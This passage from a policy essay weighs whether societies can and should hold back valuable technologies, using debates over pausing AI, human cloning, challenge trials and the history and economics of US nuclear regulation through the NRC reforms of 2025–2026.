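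AI Impacts' three cases do not refute the claim either. The gains it estimates for a country that used geoengineering unilaterally, or for a drug company with a faster vaccine trial, are not overwhelming. Nuclear power had coal and gas as substitutes, although much of the harm from burning them fell on people who did not make the decision. For a fair test, researchers would need to set the thresholds first and then estimate what each decision-maker expected to gain at the time. Neither Mechanize nor AI Impacts has done this.

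Decision-makers' expectations of a technology can also differ greatly from what it would deliver. Even if artificial general intelligence is, as Belrose puts it, "almost by definition, the most useful invention ever created", a government cannot tell from that whether a particular project will succeed. Heninger points out that policy-makers do not know that AI will bring the promised wealth, only that somebody is telling them it will. People have made similar promises about many other technologies.

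### Predictions that did not come true

Confident forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 2024 Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, reviewed what the magazine WIRED had published about human cloning between 1997 and 2002. In 1998 it ran an essay by Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human. Seed called cloning inevitable and said that if he did not do it, someone else would. On its February 2001 cover, WIRED said that someone would clone a human within twelve months. The head of one biotechnology company told the magazine that it had probably happened already, because the procedure was "too bloody easy". Karpf notes that human cloning is still science fiction.

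Karpf thinks these forecasters were wrong to picture science as the work of a lone genius who breaks the rules, because such research takes a team, a laboratory and a lot of money. University scientists who cloned a child in secret would have had to lie to their ethics review board and falsify their annual reports, and everyone involved would have risked their job. They could also have failed, since cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts.

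Zimmerman argues more generally that technology develops in the directions that receive resources. Private investors will accept a known risk, but they rarely pay for basic research when nobody can tell whether anything will come of it. Governments therefore have considerable influence over which feasible paths scientists explore. In biomedicine, researchers moved towards gene editing and gene therapy instead of cloning. He adds that an early choice can change which technologies come later, because new technologies build on existing ones.

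Karpf gives good evidence against forecasts with dates and against the claim that some rogue scientist will always step in. His evidence cannot refute Bostrom, who gives no date. It is also ambiguous evidence of restraint, because the harder cloning was, the more likely it is that difficulty, rather than ethics, held it back. His point about funding is weaker once companies can see a market, as Mechanize's founders believe they can.

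Karpf also objects that calling a technology inevitable lets people avoid explaining why anyone should want it. This criticism applies only partly to Mechanize, which does argue that automation would be good, for example because it could lead to cures that greatly lengthen lives.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Some people think a ban on advanced AI could last, but only with terrible consequences. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

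Before he co-founded Mechanize, Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would hold advanced AI back for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He worried about how governments would sustain a lasting ban. He argued that they cannot even eliminate tax havens, and that a country that defected from an AI ban would gain far more than a tax haven does.

Enforcement would get harder every year as computing became cheaper. Barnett assumed that the price of computation halves every two to three years. If a hardware ban raised the cost elevenfold, falling prices would cancel the increase after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. Eventually people all over the world could afford to train advanced AI, and he thought only a worldwide police state could stop them.

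Belrose shared this fear. She doubted that countries would agree to a global pause, because each would gain by refusing to sign or by cheating. She also thought that enforcing one would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She expected a pause in only some countries to drive research underground or to places with weaker safety rules.

Heninger answered them in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also for AI Impacts. He asks the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might well predict a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, a regulator gradually tightened its rules, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger admits that his dates are not quite fair, since construction began on one plant in 2013 and ended on another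 in 2016.

He also disputes that research moves to wherever the rules are weakest. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and those clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. American regulation seems to have slowed nuclear research around the world, and countries that still build reactors use types designed before 1970. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did. Heninger says those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research remained in the West.

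These examples show that a restriction can last for decades and slow a whole field without a world government. They do not fully address Barnett and Belrose's fear, which depends on AI being far more profitable than reactors and, in time, far cheaper to build. Heninger replies that progress in algorithms would slow sharply under a long pause because money and talent would move to other industries. That would weaken Barnett's calculation, which projects past trends into a period when a ban would discourage the work behind them. But one of Heninger's own examples, the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons in breach of a treaty it had signed, supports the other side. A ban on something valuable to an army may need much stricter inspection than civilian nuclear power did.

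The two sides disagree less about shorter pauses. According to Heninger, Barnett accepts that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause by gradually tightening regulation, but thinks a 1,000-year pause would take something more dramatic. Heninger says most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years. He doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and a regime that even its own elite no longer believes in will not survive.

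## Whether the caution was justified, and what the three views disagree on

People who hold the third view agree that societies turn down valuable technologies, but they think this restraint was a serious mistake. Korzekwa, in his essay for AI Impacts, calls public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken".

### Nuclear power and challenge trials as mistakes

Jack Devanney, whose company is developing a reactor for Indonesia, wrote the book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. He believes reactors could supply electricity more cheaply than coal if regulators let them. In *Conflict of interest yes please*, he traces the problem to how governments set up their regulators. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as keep it safe. Congress then split the commission and told the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider only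 safety. In Devanney's view, an agency with that mandate and the final say over approvals guarantees stagnation, because it ignores both the value of the electricity and the harm from whatever power stations run instead. When he and his colleagues asked Indonesian officials to weigh nuclear power against coal, one replied that coal's problems were no concern of a nuclear regulator.

Devanney prefers the older arrangements in the United States, France and Japan, where the people responsible for safety also answered for the supply of electricity. His best example is France, where the state utility effectively set its own safety standards in the 1970s and, by his account, its plants have harmed no member of the public. Japan is a much worse example because the Fukushima disaster happened under the kind of arrangement he recommends. Until then, Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry in charge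 of energy supply.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, brought Devanney's argument to more readers with a summary of the book. Crawford (2021) found the argument compelling but said he was new to the subject and wanted to hear counterarguments. Crawford (2023) extends the criticism to medicine and argues that the whole practice of requiring official approval in advance is broken. In his account, a disaster leads a government to create a review process, and a later disaster leads it to make the process stricter. Hardly anyone loosens the rules afterwards, because that looks like not caring about safety. He quotes a rough estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that ethics review of medical research saves a handful of people a year and causes 10,000 to 100,000 deaths.

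Advocates of human challenge trials make a similar complaint. In *The Case for Challenge Trials*, her opening essay in a 2021 debate between bioethicists, Flanigan writes that each day of delay adds to an "invisible graveyard" of people whom earlier vaccines would have saved. She also thinks that turning volunteers away wrongs them. Officials allow people to fight fires, climb rocks and donate organs, so she sees no good reason to stop an informed adult from taking a risk to speed up a vaccine.

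Flanigan blamed needless delay and excessive caution for most of the half a million American Covid deaths up to that point. Her two opponents, Ben Bramble and Charles Weijer, thought this greatly exaggerated and blamed governments that had failed to impose measures such as masks and distancing. Weijer added that a challenge trial takes 12 to 18 months to prepare. If he is right, challenge trials could not have sped up the first Covid vaccines, and refusing them caused far fewer deaths than Flanigan thought.

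### Asymmetric blame

Crawford and Devanney think regulators are responding sensibly to asymmetric blame, which AI Impacts calls "asymmetric justice", rather than acting out of malice or opposition to technology. Officials who refuse something useful usually escape blame because nobody can identify the people it would have helped.

Crawford's clearest example comes from a former official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1980s, the official's team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

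Suppose a product has probability *p* of being harmful, and approving a harmful product would do damage *B* to the official's career. The expected career damage from approval is then *pB*. If refusal doesn't hurt the official's career and a successful approval earns no credit, the official does better to refuse whenever *p* is above zero, even if the product would save thousands of lives.

This explains why regulators might refuse too often, but it doesn't show that any particular refusal was wrong. An official who cared only about avoiding blame would have made the wrong decision about insulin but the right one about thalidomide, a sedative the FDA kept off the American market. Thalidomide harmed some 10,000 babies in Europe, where companies sold it to pregnant women.

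In May 2025 the White House ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, so the regulator can now be blamed for being slow too. Geiger (2026) writes in *The transformation of the NRC* that 2025 changed the agency's membership, mandate and relationship with the executive branch more than any comparable period in the previous four decades. But the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2025) warns that so many legal changes at once are overwhelming the NRC and could unsettle the investors they were meant to encourage.

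Other incentives may matter as much as blame. According to Crawford's summary of Devanney, companies pay the NRC close to $300 for each hour it spends reviewing their applications, so a slow review brings in more money. In a less cynical account, Breakthrough Journal describes an agency that has become better at refining its analytical tools but worse at using them to reach decisions, so disagreements lead to delay.

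Devanney (2025), in *Is there a third way?*, argues that whoever makes the decision must face a real penalty for too much caution as well as for too little. He can think of only two ways to arrange this. One body could be responsible for both the power supply and its safety, or the company that supplies the power could have to pay for any harm it causes. Crawford also likes the idea of liability. By his account, factory injuries in the early twentieth century eventually fell by around 90% after the law made it easier for injured workers to get compensation. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns and has insured, so liability gives less protection against the rare, enormous accidents that people fear most from reactors.

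### The case for precaution

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf (2025) defend the nuclear rules in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They wrote it because AI companies want nuclear electricity for their data centres and governments have begun to relax safety rules to speed up construction. They argue that the nuclear industry's good safety record comes from the rules that governments are now weakening. In their view, splitting atoms is neither simple nor naturally safe, and major accidents have repeatedly followed overconfidence and declining safety discipline.

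The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* supports this reading of the record. It attributes the limited harm so far mainly to constant spending on safety. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, for example, needs over seven times as many employees and consultants as a fossil-fuel station of similar output. Weijer makes a similar argument about challenge trials. Thousands of people have volunteered since the 1970s and none has died as a result. He credits this to researchers' practice of using infections that are mild or curable, whereas Covid had no cure.

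However, a good record is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that strict rules prevented disasters or that the technology was fairly safe and the rules were excessive. Devanney's French plants suggest that looser supervision can work, and Fukushima that it can fail badly, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the rules.

The defenders also point out that some harms are hard to reverse. A regulator who delays a safe reactor can approve it later, but nobody can quickly undo the contamination of a region, and nuclear waste must be managed for thousands of years. Guerra and Khlaaf add that a serious accident could permanently destroy public trust and prevent nuclear power from helping to reduce carbon emissions. Devanney partly agrees, since he accepts that too little attention to safety can lead people to reject a technology altogether. But delay can also do irreversible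 harm, as when people die waiting for a vaccine, so the argument about irreversibility is strongest where delay costs only money.

People who live near a reactor did not necessarily consent to the risk. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that society could justify exposing them because nuclear power served homes and produced little carbon dioxide, but that this justification disappears if the electricity goes to data centres whose benefits are unproven. However, refusing a reactor also exposes people to risk without their consent if a coal plant runs in its place.

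Volunteers in challenge trials, by contrast, have consented, so Weijer relies on the duties of doctors. He imagines a healthy woman who wants to donate her heart to save a brilliant Covid researcher. She knows she would die, and her donation might save many lives, but her doctors should still refuse because they have a duty not to harm her. The example shows that consent is not always enough, though it leaves open how much risk is too much, since doctors do remove kidneys from willing donors, who gain no medical benefit.

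Bramble objects to challenge trials because he thinks a society becomes complacent and prepares badly for the next crisis when it lets a few people risk their lives so that the rest can avoid small burdens such as wearing masks. Flanigan replies that ordinary vaccine trials also ask a few volunteers to take risks for the public, and that faster vaccines might save enough lives to outweigh any complacency.

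The two sides also disagree about the science of radiation. American rules are based on the no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely safe, and they require exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable". Korzekwa has the impression that most scientists reject the radiation models the NRC uses. Guerra and Khlaaf give better evidence for the opposite, citing repeated endorsements of the no-threshold model by the United Nations committee on radiation and the main international body for radiation protection. But those bodies recommend it as a practical basis for protection, and Guerra and Khlaaf accept that the risk at low doses is hard to estimate.

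Crawford says the second rule prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap, because any saving gives the regulator room to demand more safety. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the word "reasonably" already requires regulators to weigh the cost of each further reduction in dose. They concede that regulators may in practice minimise the dose regardless of cost, but they would correct that practice and keep the rule.

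### A test for a worthwhile delay

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to settle. Suppose that using a technology would bring a gain of *G* a year and that a government delays it for *T* years. The delay costs *G* × *T*. It is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss from accidents by more than that. If an accident would cost *L*, and the delay lowers its probability from *p* to *q*, the condition is:

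(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G* × *T*

Suppose a new kind of power station would be worth $2 billion a year to a country, and the government postpones it for five years to allow more testing. The delay costs $10 billion in lost benefits. If a serious accident would cost $200 billion, the testing has to lower the probability of an accident by more than five percentage points to justify the delay.

Suppose the engineers think testing would lower the probability from 8% to 2%. The expected loss falls by $12 billion, which is $2 billion more than the delay costs. But suppose the true probability without testing was only 4% and testing lowers it to 1%. The expected loss then falls by $6 billion, so the delay leaves the country $4 billion worse off.

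The answer therefore depends on whether the original risk was 8% or 4%, and experience would not quickly settle which is correct. Suppose twenty other countries had already built the power station without the extra tests, and exactly one had suffered an accident. The chance of that result is about 33% if the risk is 8% and 37% if it is 4%, so it would only slightly favour the 4% figure.

Real estimates of how often nuclear reactors have serious accidents differ by far more than a factor of two. According to Crawford's summary, the industry used to claim that a reactor would have a serious accident less than once in a million years of operation. Devanney counts three major disasters in under 15,000 reactor-years and expects about one accident every 3,000 reactor-years. (Dividing 15,000 by three gives 5,000, but 3,000 fits if each of the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima counts separately.)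 A country with 100 reactors would have an accident about every 30 years by his estimate, and less than once every 10,000 years by the industry's.

Estimates of the damage are no better. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* reports that NRC staff, when deciding whether reactors needed filtered vents, estimated that a release on the scale of Fukushima would cause an average of $2 billion in damage outside the plant. By December 2016, Japan's official estimate for Fukushima itself was about $125 billion. This error fits poorly with the theory of asymmetric blame, because underestimating the damage makes a safety measure look less worthwhile.

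The New Atlantis found estimates of Chernobyl's death toll ranging from 200 to 985,000. Some of the gap comes from questions that data cannot settle, such as whether to count small increases in cancer across all of Europe. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-science" because they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them.

The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses, which is the subject of the argument about consent. It treats the benefits as postponed, although Korzekwa's account of nuclear costs suggests that a long delay can also prevent builders from learning to make a technology cheaper. If a ban has no end date, *T* has no limit, so it makes more sense to compare the gain forgone each year with the harm avoided each year.

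### Four questions that divide the three views

The test cannot settle whether people really resisted a technology or whether they could resist AI. Three groups disagree on those points: those who think restraint is common, those who think useful technologies always arrive, and those who think restraint was a mistake. Their disagreement depends on four questions.

1. Could an actor have captured the gain? If not, leaving the technology unused took little self-denial, and Mechanize's founders can dismiss the case as a weak temptation. Devanney and Crawford need not care, because society lost the benefit whoever would have profited.
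2. Did ethics or safety stop it? Grace and Devanney both need the answer to be yes. If reactors were simply a poor investment, nuclear power is an example of neither restraint nor excessive caution.
3. Has the restraint lasted? A restraint of several decades counts against the claim that somebody soon takes every profitable step, but not against Bostrom's conjecture, which has no deadline. For those who regret the restraint, every extra year adds to the cost.
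4. Does AI share the relevant features? Korzekwa points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of units built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. That would make *L* so large that even a small reduction in the probability of disaster could justify a long delay.

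## Nuclear power in the United States: safety rules or economics?

Nuclear reactors generate slightly under 20% of American electricity, and most of them date from the 1970s and 1980s. No federal law forbids new ones, but the only reactors started after 1978 that have gone into service are two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI Impacts describes this as almost a de facto moratorium. Whether the lack of new reactors counts as restraint depends on how far safety rules, rather than poor economics, caused it.

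### Why construction matters so much

Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run. Brian Potter's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), published by the think tank Institute for Progress, attributes 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity to construction, including financing. In a gas-fired plant, fuel can make up 70% of the cost.

Analysts use two measures to compare power plants. The overnight construction cost is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it overnight, with no time for interest to build up. The levelised cost is the average price per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity that would just cover everything the owner spends over the plant's life:

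levelised cost = present value of all costs ÷ present value of all electricity generated

The costs include construction, interest, fuel, staff and repairs. "Present value" means that money or electricity counts for less the later it comes, discounted at a rate that reflects the return lenders and investors demand.

The policy scholar Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites an official estimate of $7,821 per kilowatt for the overnight cost of a large new reactor. If the owner pays this off over 40 years at 7% interest and the reactor runs 92% of the time, the recent American average, construction adds about $73 to the cost of each MWh. For a new gas plant that costs $898 per kilowatt and runs as often, construction adds about $8. The gas plant's owner also has to buy fuel, which cost about $13 per MWh in 2020 and $44 in 2022. At 10% interest, the construction cost per MWh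 rises from $73 to $99 for the reactor, but only from $8 to $11 for the gas plant.

Delays also make a plant more expensive because interest accumulates during construction. If a builder spends evenly over five years at 7% interest, the interest adds about 15% to the overnight cost (the cost excluding interest) before the plant sells any electricity. Over fourteen years, it adds about 61%.

### From Bodega Bay to Three Mile Island

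In the early 1960s the utility Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco and the San Andreas fault. Residents protested, and the company dropped the plan in 1964. AI Impacts considers this an early success for a movement that later created national organisations such as Friends of the Earth. The protesters also had a good case. According to Potter, engineers had not allowed for earthquakes in nuclear plants before this proposal, and later analysis showed that severe earthquakes threatened far more places than anyone had thought.

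Utilities elsewhere kept ordering reactors. Between 1964 and 1967 they bought several under "turnkey" contracts, in which the manufacturer promised a finished plant at a fixed price. Only one of these plants cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money, according to Devanney's *Where did the turnkey contracts go*. But costs soon began to rise. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* traces early estimates of the increase to a government report of March 1968.

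In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review environmental effects at every stage of licensing. According to Pielke, the commission stopped licensing plants for eighteen months while it rewrote its procedures. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Potter quotes an industry estimate that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

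Many rules changed during construction, so crews sometimes had to alter or remove finished work. In a 1980 study of workers at nuclear sites, the average worker lost 11 hours a week to a lack of materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours to redoing work. Altogether, workers lost almost 75% of their time.

Utilities also had other reasons to reconsider new plants. The Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* describes how rising electricity prices in the mid-1970s led to closer scrutiny of what utilities spent on them. Demand for electricity had also become harder to predict. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that 40% of all American cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island.

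The Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in March 1979, injured nobody but caused panic across the country. It came twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear plant close to disaster. New reactor orders fell to zero. Regulators also demanded changes to plants still under construction. Those that opened had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, according to figures Pielke cites.

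### Vogtle

The federal government tried to revive the industry in the 2000s. Congress offered subsidies in 2005, and utilities proposed more than 30 reactors but dropped nearly all of them. According to *The Next Nuclear Renaissance?* (Thomas, 2025), the plants looked too risky in states with competitive electricity markets, even with subsidies, and utilities in states that regulate prices feared that officials would not let them pass cost overruns on to customers.

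Only Georgia and South Carolina went ahead, after passing laws that let utilities charge customers for the plants years before they were due to open. Each state chose two AP1000 reactors, designed by the American manufacturer Westinghouse.

Safety rules caused some of the trouble with building Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. In 2009, seven years after the company had applied for approval, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made it redesign the containment building to withstand an aircraft strike. But the builders also started work with an incomplete design and had to train about 30,000 workers with no experience of nuclear construction. At various points, 40–80% of components failed their tests.

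Westinghouse had agreed to finish both projects for fixed prices that proved far too low, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. The South Carolina utility abandoned its reactors that August, after their estimated cost rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion. Vogtle 3 and 4 opened in July 2023 and April 2024, six or seven years late, and cost more than twice the forecast. Pielke puts the total at about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt including interest. On the assumptions used above, this adds $146 to the cost of each MWh.

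### The $16 billion estimate

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, estimates what the United States loses each year because new reactors are so expensive. He imagines that better regulation had made reactors cheap and that they had replaced another fuel in generating 20% of the country's electricity. He chose 20% because shifts of about that size have happened without major changes to the rest of the grid. For example, coal's share fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022.

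The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, so 20% is 800 TWh, or 800 million MWh. Heninger assumes that well-regulated nuclear power would cost $20 less per MWh than coal. The direct saving would be 800 million × $20, or $16 billion a year. That is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity.

Heninger uses the same method to estimate the effects on health and the climate. He assumes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear, with most of the fossil fuel deaths caused by air pollution. He assumes emissions of 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour for coal, 500 for gas and 3 for nuclear, and values the harm from each tonne at $51.

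| Yearly effect of moving 800 TWh to nuclear | From coal | From gas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct saving | $16 billion | about zero |
| Deaths avoided | about 20,000 | about 2,400 |
| Carbon dioxide avoided | 638 million tonnes | 398 million tonnes |
| Value of avoiding it | $33 billion | $20 billion |

The direct saving compared with gas is close to zero because Heninger assumes that cheap reactors would only match the price of gas. He bases this partly on South Korea, where construction apparently costs a quarter as much as in the United States. He starts from a levelised cost of $150 per MWh for American nuclear power, of which $120 (80%) is construction. Cutting construction to a quarter of its cost leaves $30, and adding the $30 of other costs gives a total of $60 per MWh.

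The investment bank Lazard's estimates for gas run from $40 to $70 per MWh. Reactors at $60 would therefore result in anything from a $16 billion loss to an $8 billion saving in direct costs. Lazard's range for coal is $70–160, which implies a saving of $8–80 billion. Heninger's $20 per MWh is a cautious choice from a very wide range.

The coal figure describes the past better than the present. By 2022 coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity, so the imagined shift would have to replace every coal plant in the country. Owners have also already paid for most of those plants, so closing one saves its fuel and running costs but not the construction cost included in the levelised figure.

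The estimates of deaths and carbon depend less on these prices and show a large benefit even compared with gas. They assume that the extra reactors would be about as safe as existing ones. If reactors became cheap because regulators dropped rules that prevent accidents, the country would lose some of the benefit.

### What made reactors so expensive?

AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes the increases to increasingly strict safety rules and refers readers to Crawford and Potter for details. Devanney agrees, and estimates that reactors could generate electricity for $30–40 per MWh under better regulation. Peter Lang argues in *Nuclear power learning rates* (2016) that costs fell with experience until the late 1960s and then rose.

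Regulation was clearly an important cause. Potter cites a 1980 study which found that new rules between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%, to about 2.8 times its earlier level. The ninefold increase requires a further factor of about 3.3. Later rules may explain some of that, because the ninefold increase includes plants from the end of the 1970s.

The comparison may also start from an unusually low base. Manufacturers sold turnkey plants at a fixed price and had to pay for any overruns themselves, so the recorded prices may understate what the plants cost to build. Koomey and colleagues add that later reactors were much larger, and they doubt that the early reactors are a useful guide to the later ones.

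Interest rates cannot explain the ninefold rise in overnight cost, which is adjusted for inflation and excludes interest. High rates may help explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, since they add much more to the cost of a reactor than to that of a gas plant. Slower growth in electricity demand also gave utilities less reason to begin a project that would take a decade. Both factors explain the cancellations better than they explain the rising cost.

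The Three Mile Island accident cannot be the main cause of the early increase in construction costs. According to the Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy*, overnight costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors started in 1967 or later and finished before the accident.

### The dispute over Lovering's data

Much of this argument relies on data that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. In their summary in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, they call the United States an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants. They conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency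 to become more expensive.

They also found large differences within the United States. St Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the last American reactors of its generation, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Potter's figures imply about $9,000 for plants started in the late 1970s. These plants all had the same federal regulator, so the rules alone cannot explain the gap. Good management, or perhaps luck, must have made a considerable difference.

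Two groups of researchers criticized the study, mainly because overnight cost leaves out interest. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, note that by Lovering's figures interest made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. They compare the study with their own data on 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97% of which went over budget. The average overrun for reactors was 117%, compared with 13% for coal, gas and similar plants.

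This objection is strong against using overnight cost to judge whether a reactor is a good investment, but weaker against blaming regulation, because a rule that delays construction also adds to the interest. Overnight cost is the better measure for finding out why the construction work itself became more expensive.

The critics also doubt the South Korean figures. Koomey and colleagues say that South Korea is the only country in the study where costs fell in the modern era, and that the figures come from its nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. Gilbert and colleagues found that the study gives the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. If the true costs are higher, Heninger's estimates of $60 per MWh and of what Americans would pay for well-regulated nuclear power are both too low.

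### Where the money went

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied the causes more directly. They first used overnight costs for 107 American plants to check whether companies learned to build a particular design more cheaply. Across the industry, costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, and in three of those the first plant was the cheapest.

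The researchers then divided the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compared their costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The reactor's hardware had changed little, but companies were paying many more professionals to design, check and manage the work. A government cost report from 1988 attributed this to new safety rules and companies' reactions to them, but also to low morale and to starting construction before the engineering was ready.

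To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to direct interference with construction for safety reasons, such as inspections, and roughly another 30% to research and development, mainly the AP1000's much thicker steel shell. Most of the rest came from falling productivity that no rule directly required.

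Potter uses the 30% figure to claim that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The study does not support this, because the figure covers only containment buildings, and for the period from 1976 to 2017. These buildings made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. But safety was also one reason for the redesign, and rules may have indirectly reduced productivity, so the total effect of regulation on containment costs was probably above 30%. The study also begins after many of the new rules had been introduced.

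Productivity at nuclear sites was poor even by the standards of the construction industry. Across American construction, the rate at which workers installed materials fell by about 14% over the period, but at nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast. At Vogtle and the South Carolina site, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in the industry's guidelines. The long gap in construction was part of the cause, because it had left companies without experienced workers and suppliers. Regulation helped create that gap, so its effects outlasted the rules of the 1970s.

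Safety rules, especially those that changed during construction, seem to have been a large cause of the increase in construction costs, and possibly the largest. Nobody has shown that they caused most of it. They cannot explain every decision to cancel a plant. Since natural gas became cheap, a utility could reasonably prefer gas even if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were much easier to deal with.

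Sixteen states have restricted new nuclear plants since the 1970s, but their official reasons are not a reliable guide to their motives. In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety but that states may refuse a plant on economic grounds, and it upheld California's moratorium as an economic measure. Legislators who feared an accident therefore had good reason to cite economics instead.

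### Who would have gained

Most of the benefit in Heninger's estimate would not have gone to the companies that decide whether to build reactors. If we value each life at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use, avoiding 20,000 deaths is worth $200 billion a year. The $16 billion direct saving is then about 6% of the total benefit of replacing coal. Cleaner air and a stable climate mostly benefit other people, and they earn the utility nothing unless the government taxes pollution or pays for clean electricity.

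A utility might not have kept much of the $16 billion either. Where officials set electricity prices according to cost, they can pass savings on to customers. In a competitive market, the owner can keep more of the gain but bears more of the risk that construction will go wrong. The incentive for any one company was therefore much smaller than the loss to the country.

Customers can lose a lot of money when a reactor project fails. Households in Georgia and South Carolina began paying for new reactors in 2009–2010, and those in South Carolina never received any electricity from theirs.

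Utilities do not bear the full cost of an accident. Under a 1957 law, American reactor owners share a compensation pool that now holds about $15.5 billion, far less than the official estimate of the damage from Fukushima. Most of the harm from a disaster on that scale would fall on other people, so nuclear power fits AI Impacts' idea of an uninternalised downside well, even though the builder's gain was modest.

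### The policy reversal of 2025 and 2026

The May 2025 order to speed up reactor licensing also told the NRC to rewrite its rules. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the commission had nine months to propose new rules and eighteen months, or until November 2026, to finish them. It has made several important changes:

- In March 2026 it approved an optional licensing route for advanced reactors. As Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains, the new rule omits the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" but still refers to the commission's general radiation standards.
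- Since May 2026, applicants have been able to rely on general findings for many environmental questions. The National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) says these cover up to 100 of the 119 issues the commission examined, provided that the reactor and site meet set conditions.
- In October 2026 it decided to let companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects.
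- In November 2026 it published strict deadlines for legal challenges to licences. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls this the biggest change to its hearing procedures since 2004.

Critics fear that the commission will become less independent and less thorough. Opponents of the October rule argued that test data from military projects might be secret and that those projects accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself, but it has fewer experienced people to do so. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying the agency has lost its "most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. The commission also narrowed the role of its committee of outside safety advisers in November,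 according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

The government has also offered up to $1.52 billion in loan guarantees to reopen Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022 and would be the first American reactor to return from decommissioning. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reports that repairs have delayed the reopening by about a year. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and a fuel assembly tipped over during loading.

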